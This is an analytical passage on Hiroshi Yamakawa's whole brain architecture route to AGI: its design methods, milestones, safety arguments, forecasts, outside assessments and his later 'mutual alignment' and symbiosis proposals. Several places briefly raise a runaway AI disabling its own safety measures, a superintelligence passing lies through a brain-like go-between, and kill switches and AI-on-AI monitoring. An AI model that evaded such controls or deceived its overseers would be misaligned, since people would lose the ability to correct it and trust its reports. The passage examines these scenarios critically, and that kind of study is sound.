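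### From the design to a working program

Programs with several learning components are hard to control, because each component may learn something other than what its designer intended. Yamakawa therefore recommends stub-driven development, in which programmers first build the whole system from simple components that follow fixed rules, then replace them one at a time with components that learn. For the basal ganglia, they might start with a hand-written table of action values and replace it with a learning actor once the rest of the system works. BriCA is one of several platforms that could run the finished system.

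Each program built this way handles only the task that its HCD assumes, so the problem of generality remains. Yamakawa plans to solve this through merge development. Suppose one team has written a program that finds routes, another has written one that recalls past events, and both programs contain a component for the same part of the hippocampus. The teams can use the shared BIF to identify these as the components to merge. They can then keep whichever is more faithful to the brain or write a new one that combines the strengths of both.

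The brain information flow (BIF) does not specify how components should encode their outputs. Yamakawa acknowledged that components for the same circuit may do different jobs under different hypothetical component diagrams (HCDs). If one component outputs positions and another outputs memories, neither can replace the other until someone finds an encoding that serves both purposes. Merging components is supposed to produce generality, but it was still only planned in 2021.

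To keep programs from diverging from the brain, Yamakawa listed four measures of fidelity. Structural similarity is the match between the program's layout and the BIF. Functional similarity is the match between a component's behaviour during a task and the behaviour described in the HCD. Activity reproducibility is how well a component reproduces features of real neural activity, such as its timing. The fourth measure is the performance of the whole program. He also suggested disabling components and comparing the effects with those of brain injury.

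A program could score well on functional similarity by faithfully implementing a mistaken HCD, so the comparison with neural activity is the more demanding test. Performance is useful to measure but is a poor sign of fidelity to the brain, since a program unlike the brain can also perform well.

### A map of the whole brain

Yamakawa set four milestones on the way to AGI. The first three are, in order, a BIF, an HCD and integrated software, each covering almost the whole brain. In the fourth, researchers look for AGI by running that software in a virtual environment and updating its constraints as neuroscience advances.

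The first milestone is the closest to completion. According to its design guide, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative had compiled BIF data for the entire brain, called WholeBIF, by April 2024. But Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) wrote in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* that covering the entire brain would require ways to extract anatomy from the literature automatically. WholeBIF probably spans the brain but lacks much of the detail that designers need. Under the guide, designers add missing circuits and connections as they work.

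Automation would help, since Fukawa and colleagues needed 77 papers for one function. A University of Tokyo publication list includes a 2023 project by Ashihara, Yamakawa and others that used "dialogue prompts" to extract descriptions of brain regions and their connections from papers. The term suggests that they used a chat-based language model. A companion presentation addressed the credibility of the extracted information.

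Some outside evidence suggests that language models can help with this kind of work. In *Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models*, Thompson, He and colleagues (2025) used them to supply anatomical knowledge for tractography, which reconstructs the brain's fibre bundles from scans. Their approach made the filtering of the reconstructed fibres more sensitive, and they could add scientific papers as a further check. However, filtering scan data is easier than building a BIF because the scan already provides the candidate connections.

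### Designs for parts of the brain

The second milestone, an HCD for almost the whole brain, is much further off. Designers publish their work through BRAES, a web portal that opened in February 2023 for submitting, reviewing and sharing BRA data under an open licence. The data sets cover individual structures. One from July 2024 describes part of the hippocampus.

*Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, published by Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues in January 2025, covers the circuit that repeats across the neocortex, for which the laboratory had once tried to specify a master algorithm. They collected anatomy from seven publications and assigned each population of excitatory cells a role in Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs in light of evidence. In their scheme, layer 4 carries evidence from the senses, one type of cell in layer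 5 carries the expectation, and another type in layer 5 carries the updated belief.

Suppose the circuit assigns a probability of 0.6 to an object being on the left and 0.4 to it being on the right. A new image arrives that is twice as likely if the object is on the right. The circuit multiplies 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 2, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability for the right rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57.

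Experimenters could check the design's predictions about the activity of each layer. But Yamauchi and colleagues chose a subset of the known connections to suit the computation, and they warned that the literature underreports connections to inhibitory cells. They also chose the algorithm beforehand, so the fit between anatomy and function is weaker evidence than it looks. They published design data that others could use to build a simulation.

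### Software that runs

The most developed plan for the third milestone, integrated software, is the whole-brain probabilistic generative model. A probabilistic generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. A robot with such a model might treat "cup" as a hidden cause of a shape, a feel and a spoken word, and infer it from any of them. In *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021), Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues proposed building every module in this form. Such modules are easier to combine than modules designed on different principles, and because they all pass probabilities to each other, they can learn as one system. This would help with a problem the BriCA developers raised in 2015, that learning in one module can disrupt the modules that depend on it.

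Robots have run prototypes in at least two experiments. In one, a robot learned concepts of objects and the words for them by interacting with people and real objects. In another, a robot learned to use objects from its own experience. Taniguchi and colleagues explain that the prototypes' main design followed a 1999 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya rather than a BRA. In Doya's proposal, the neocortex learns without labels, the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cerebellum learns from corrections. The robots' success supports that coarse three-way division and the use of probabilistic models, but it cannot show that detailed wiring helps. Taniguchi and colleagues called matching their models to the BRA one of their most significant challenges.

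The first efforts modelled single functions. Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa followed the SCID steps in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021), and *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) applied the same approach to how speech combines sounds into words. By November 2025, BRA-based models had also been used in robots. Taniguchi (2025) listed examples of the models and their uses, along with the remaining obstacles, in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*. These robots go a step beyond design data, but a model of one region or function is still far from software for almost the whole brain.

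In 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues wrote in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". They proposed a framework that would take developers from an HCD to a program and then evaluate the program in several ways.

Yuji Ichisugi, who helped start the 2013 seminar, was at a similar stage with a separate design. Its central component is a set of learned behaviour rules that represents the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex. Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues reported in *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture* (2025) that the individual techniques worked and that integrating them looked possible.

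The fourth milestone consists of experiments on the integrated software, so it can't be reached before the third. Yamakawa accepted that something might still be missing even when all the brain's mechanisms appeared to work together, but he expected researchers to be able to identify it then. His government grant for BRA-driven development runs until March 2027. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists the grant at about ¥74 million.

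## Safety claims, forecasts and outside judgements

Yamakawa also thought that following the brain would make AGI safer. In his April 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, he gave two reasons: an AI built like a brain would share human values and be easier to communicate with, and it would belong to everyone if many people developed it together in the open.

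### Would a brain-like AI share human values?

Yamakawa's example was an AI that looks after children, which would need to understand how a child feels. He thought this amounted to value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act on human values. But it is possible to understand feelings without caring about them, as a con artist does when he can tell that someone is frightened. An AI that thinks like a person may well be easier to talk to, but that alone would not make it safe.

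The claim about values is harder to defend. All humans have roughly the same brain architecture, yet they disagree about what matters and some do terrible harm. Copying the architecture would at best produce a mind with values somewhere in the human range.

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, describes the brain as large learning systems, such as the cortex, combined with specific reflexes that evolution built into areas such as the hypothalamus and brain stem. Programmers who copied the learning systems would still have to write a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad, and nobody yet knows what the right one is. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, they could write any reward function they liked, and the wrong one would produce an AGI "callously indifferent to human welfare".

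The laboratory's designs fit this account. Its maze agent was meant to learn to seek whatever the experimenters rewarded, and its brain-like layout did not determine what that was. The WBCA, the laboratory's map of brain connections, left out the hypothalamus.

Ichisugi had made a similar point in 2014. Emotions and desires evolved to help animals reproduce, so he saw no need to copy them. Engineers would instead design new ones that made the machine useful, such as pleasure at doing a task well. They might also make a robot dislike physical shocks so that it didn't break itself, but he wanted this drive kept weak enough that serving people came first. If he is right, the safety of a brain-like AI depends mostly on the parts that engineers change.

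One reply is that a human-like machine could learn values from its upbringing. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay written for a prize competition, proposes building an AI that resembles the brain throughout and raising it like a child in a caring environment. People know much more about how children develop morally than about how an alien mind would. The essay also reports the opposite view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AGI, which borrows from the brain, may be the most dangerous kind.

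The proposal needs a closer copy of the brain than Yamakawa had in mind. Eth (2017) describes neuromorphic AGI as taking certain key features from the brain and having "some similarities" to it, which fits the WBA approach better than the idea of a close copy does. A caring upbringing helps only if the machine has whatever makes a child respond to care, and a rough copy could easily lack it. Neuroscientists are still studying the social abilities involved. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, large-scale brain research is needed to answer questions such as how people simulate other minds in order to cooperate.

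Yamakawa pointed out another limit in a 2015 interview, published in English by Dentsu-ho as *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* He said that the first human-level AGI should resemble the human brain if the approach succeeded, but that the resemblance would not necessarily last once AIs began to design their own successors. Two years later he suggested that AGI might go from matching one person to matching all of humanity in a few days or months. If he was right on both points, the resemblance could protect people only very briefly. The first AGI could still pass its values on to its successors, but that would need a separate argument.

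Ichisugi was more worried than Yamakawa about what an artificial brain could do that a natural one cannot. He saw serious danger in its having no natural lifespan and being able to copy or modify itself easily. He wanted manufacturers to limit the movement, learning and reasoning abilities of robots on the market to what their jobs required. He also wanted governments to regulate the development, manufacture and possession of highly intelligent robots as potential weapons. In a talk reported in Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), he said the short-term risk was misuse by people and the medium-term risk was a runaway AI that might disable all of its own safety measures.

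### Does openness make AGI a public good?

Yamakawa expected that AGI would be unlikely to become the property of one person or company if developers everywhere contributed to one shared platform. The best argument against this claim is his own comparison, in the same interview, of the spread of powerful technology to people shut in a small room with bombs. Ten people can watch and trust one another, but nobody can trust ten billion people who could each destroy everyone. He thought the greatest risk from AGI was an increase in the number of decision-makers able to cause human extinction. Giving AGI to everyone could increase that number more than anything else.

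He also suggested calculating a "half-life" for humanity from the number of such decision-makers. If 10 million people had the means to wipe out humanity, each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in any given year, and nobody stopped them, the annual risk would be about 1% and humanity would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. With 100 million people, the half-life would fall to about 7 years. These figures are only illustrative, and Yamakawa doubted that such calculations were worth much, because they leave out everyone who would try to prevent the disaster.

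Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also saw open-source code as a problem for policymakers, because it lets anyone work on AGI. Openness would also make Ichisugi's proposal harder to carry out, because it is much harder for a government to recall published code than to license a factory.

Secrecy is also dangerous, because it could leave AGI in the hands of whoever built it first, with no way for outsiders to check the design. Yamakawa hoped for some central control as well as openness. He proposed a network kill switch for AI that runs in the cloud, though this would do little to stop a copy that somebody ran privately. He also expected international organisations, governments and companies to control AI, with some AIs monitoring others.

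The laboratory estimated that a whole brain might need about 100,000 processor cores. If AGI needs that much hardware, few people could misuse a published design, but few could benefit directly from it either. Yamakawa accepted that someone would have to distribute the benefits deliberately. He suggested that Japan pay every person a basic income of ¥70,000 to ¥80,000 a month.

### The forecasts

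Around 2011 or 2012, Yamakawa answered a survey by Bostrom and others at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and estimated that human-level AGI would arrive in 2023. By 2017 WBAI had an official target of about 2030, the average of estimates by people involved in the organisation. Yamakawa was inclined to agree with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted 2029.

The 2023 estimate was too early, and it is too soon to judge the other two. People who join an organisation to build AGI probably expect it sooner than most. Yamakawa came close to admitting this when he said that WBAI, as a promoter of AGI, was not going to say it might take 100 years. If another kind of AI reached human level by 2030, WBAI would have been right about the date, but that would not be evidence for its approach.

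Yamakawa said that deep learning could partly explain about half of what the neocortex does. This is a poor measure of progress towards these dates, because he didn't explain how he had counted the functions, and "partly" could cover almost any amount of remaining work. *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's shortened version of the interview, changed the claim from half of the neocortex's functions to half of its 14 billion neurons.

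Yamakawa's forecast of what would happen after human-level AGI was bolder. Kurzweil had predicted that AI would take 16 years to get from the intelligence of one person to that of all humanity. Yamakawa thought a few days or months more likely, because the first AGI could immediately create large numbers of AI researchers working around the clock. He also pointed to shogi, where programs written by one or a few people went from the level of top players to far beyond it in a few years. But shogi has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as fast as its computer allows, while AI research also depends on experiments and hardware. Yamakawa acknowledged that a bottleneck, such as an electricity shortage, could slow progress.

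### What outsiders made of the approach

The most systematic outside assessments are two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, and the 2020 update identified 72. The update has an entry for WBAI but none for the Dwango laboratory. It classifies WBAI as a small-to-medium non-profit with humanitarian goals, open-source code and active engagement with safety. The only change it records since 2017 is a partner in Australia, so the first survey evidently classified WBAI's size, goals and safety work in the same way.

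WBAI's safety rating compared well with those of most projects in 2020, which were not active on safety, but it rested on a statement on WBAI's website that building the first AGI in a form similar to humans was relatively safe. The surveys used only published information, and Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded this claim without testing it. They gave the same rating to Susaro, a company that promised unprecedented safety and whose leader had dismissed a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios as logically incoherent. The entry for WBAI also still described Yamakawa as Dwango's director of AI more than a year after he had left the post.

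The clearest adoption of the approach was in robotics, where Taniguchi and colleagues made learning from the architecture of the human brain one of the two founding ideas of their whole-brain probabilistic generative model. Yamakawa co-authored their paper, so it is not an independent judgement. The roboticists also used the neuroscientist Kenji Doya's division of the brain into three kinds of learning. In his 2021 paper, Yamakawa thanked Doya for discussing the research with him, which shows that Doya engaged with the work but not that he endorsed it. The Future of Life Institute called Yamakawa one of Japan's leading AGI researchers, but that is not an assessment of his method.

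Few critics have addressed the WBA approach by name. Marcus's doubts about a standard cortical computation and Sapien Labs' objections to modular models concerned brain models in general, and Bostrom's warning was about a whole class of AI. In the bluntest Japanese verdict, *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"), Hayashi (2025) told an audience that AGI development was taking place only around San Francisco and between Beijing and Shanghai, and that Japan lacked the power to build AGI itself. Hayashi belongs to the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese non-profit where Yamakawa is a director. If Hayashi is right, WBAI had little chance of meeting its target from Tokyo, however good its design.

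Most researchers pursued other approaches. In 2017 Yamakawa named DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States as organisations with similar approaches, and he expected their number to grow. The low uptake counts against his hope that a shared picture of the brain would bring many groups together, but it is only weak evidence against the idea itself, since researchers also follow funding and fashion.

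### The success of language models

The leading AI systems of late 2026 come from large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Their developers stacked many copies of a general-purpose layer and let training on enormous amounts of data determine what each part would do, rather than taking the wiring from a connectome or assigning modules to brain regions. The repeated layer partly resembles the idea that the neocortex repeats one standard computation, but the success of language models did not depend on a map of how cortical areas connect.

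Yamakawa had argued that following the brain's layout would shorten the search through an impossibly large space of designs. Developers of language models found another way. They didn't have to search for the right connections between modules, because they never divided the system into modules. This seriously weakens the claim that following the brain is the fastest route to AGI.

The whole brain architecture approach remains untested, because nobody has built a system with brain-like wiring across the whole brain. Competing projects also had very unequal resources. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest AGI projects, and the largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The other two of the four were the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, both based in Lausanne, so large budgets were available for brain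 research, but they went to projects that Yamakawa didn't lead.

Engineers may also still have something to learn from the brain. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026) summarises a February 2026 talk in which Ganguli, a Stanford professor who works across AI, neuroscience and physics, said that AI needs orders of magnitude more exposure to language than people do. He added that the brain still outperforms machines in many ways. Copying whatever makes people such efficient learners could be valuable. But if it lies in the learning rules of individual cells, or in what evolution built in before birth, a diagram of connections between brain regions would not show it.

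### From control to coexistence

By 2024 Yamakawa no longer assumed that the first AGI would resemble a brain. Yamakawa (2024) wrote in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") that people should be ready to convert the earliest AGI systems into a human-brain-like form, whoever built them. He added that he and his colleagues would publish the design information as soon as possible.

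He also gave brain-like AGI a new purpose, as a mediator between people and a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. A superintelligence might think in ways that people could not follow. A brain-like AGI could think like a person at close to the superintelligence's speed, explain each side to the other and argue for human welfare. He suggested that people could trust it because they could match its computations to activity in the brain and so recognise states such as pain or empathy. He called this "brain-based interpretability".

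This is a better safety argument than the one from 2017 because it offers a way to check what the machine is doing instead of assuming that it will share human values. But engineers can read a component correctly only if they are right about what the corresponding brain region does, and they don't yet know this for most regions. Even a perfectly readable go-between could pass on a lie from the superintelligence. Yamakawa also did not explain how to convert a finished AGI of another kind, or why its owners would agree to it.

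His view of control had changed too. In 2017 he had proposed the kill switch and predicted that international bodies would control AI. In 2024 he argued that alignment research had limits because it treated superintelligence as a tool. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligences recognise each other's dignity and sovereignty and adjust to each other. He also listed "successor" as a possible role for brain-like AI, meaning a descendant whose survival humanity should support. Ichisugi had rejected that idea in his 2015 talk, arguing that artificial beings lack the resilience of living things and would probably die out.

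Much of Yamakawa's safety work now takes place through the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), founded in 2023 and chaired by Koichi Takahashi, one of his deputies at WBAI. In the programme of OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance*, Takahashi said that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI. In an online comment, Yamakawa attributed this partly to a culture of polytheism and friendly anime robots, which he said led people to see AI as a partner and underestimate the danger. In 2017 he had presented the same culture as an advantage.

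He returned to the more hopeful view on 13 June 2025 with a manifesto calling for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. The English announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, draws on Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions and warns that one-sided control may stop working as AI becomes more autonomous. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa's (2025) invitation to a public discussion that July, reported more than 170 signatures but also some hesitation. On 1 January 2026, ALIGN launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), chaired by Yamakawa, to continue this work.

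An obvious objection to *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* is that people can live safely beside a superintelligence only if they have already solved the alignment problem. A commenter defending the manifesto on the forum LessWrong replied that it implies more spending on alignment and control, and is also a way to prepare for the possibility that control fails and AI turns out neither fully aligned nor fully hostile. Planning for that case is reasonable. But the same commenter noted that, as Yamakawa accepts, people would have limited value to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. Its willingness to live alongside them would then depend largely on its values, which engineers do not yet know how to set.
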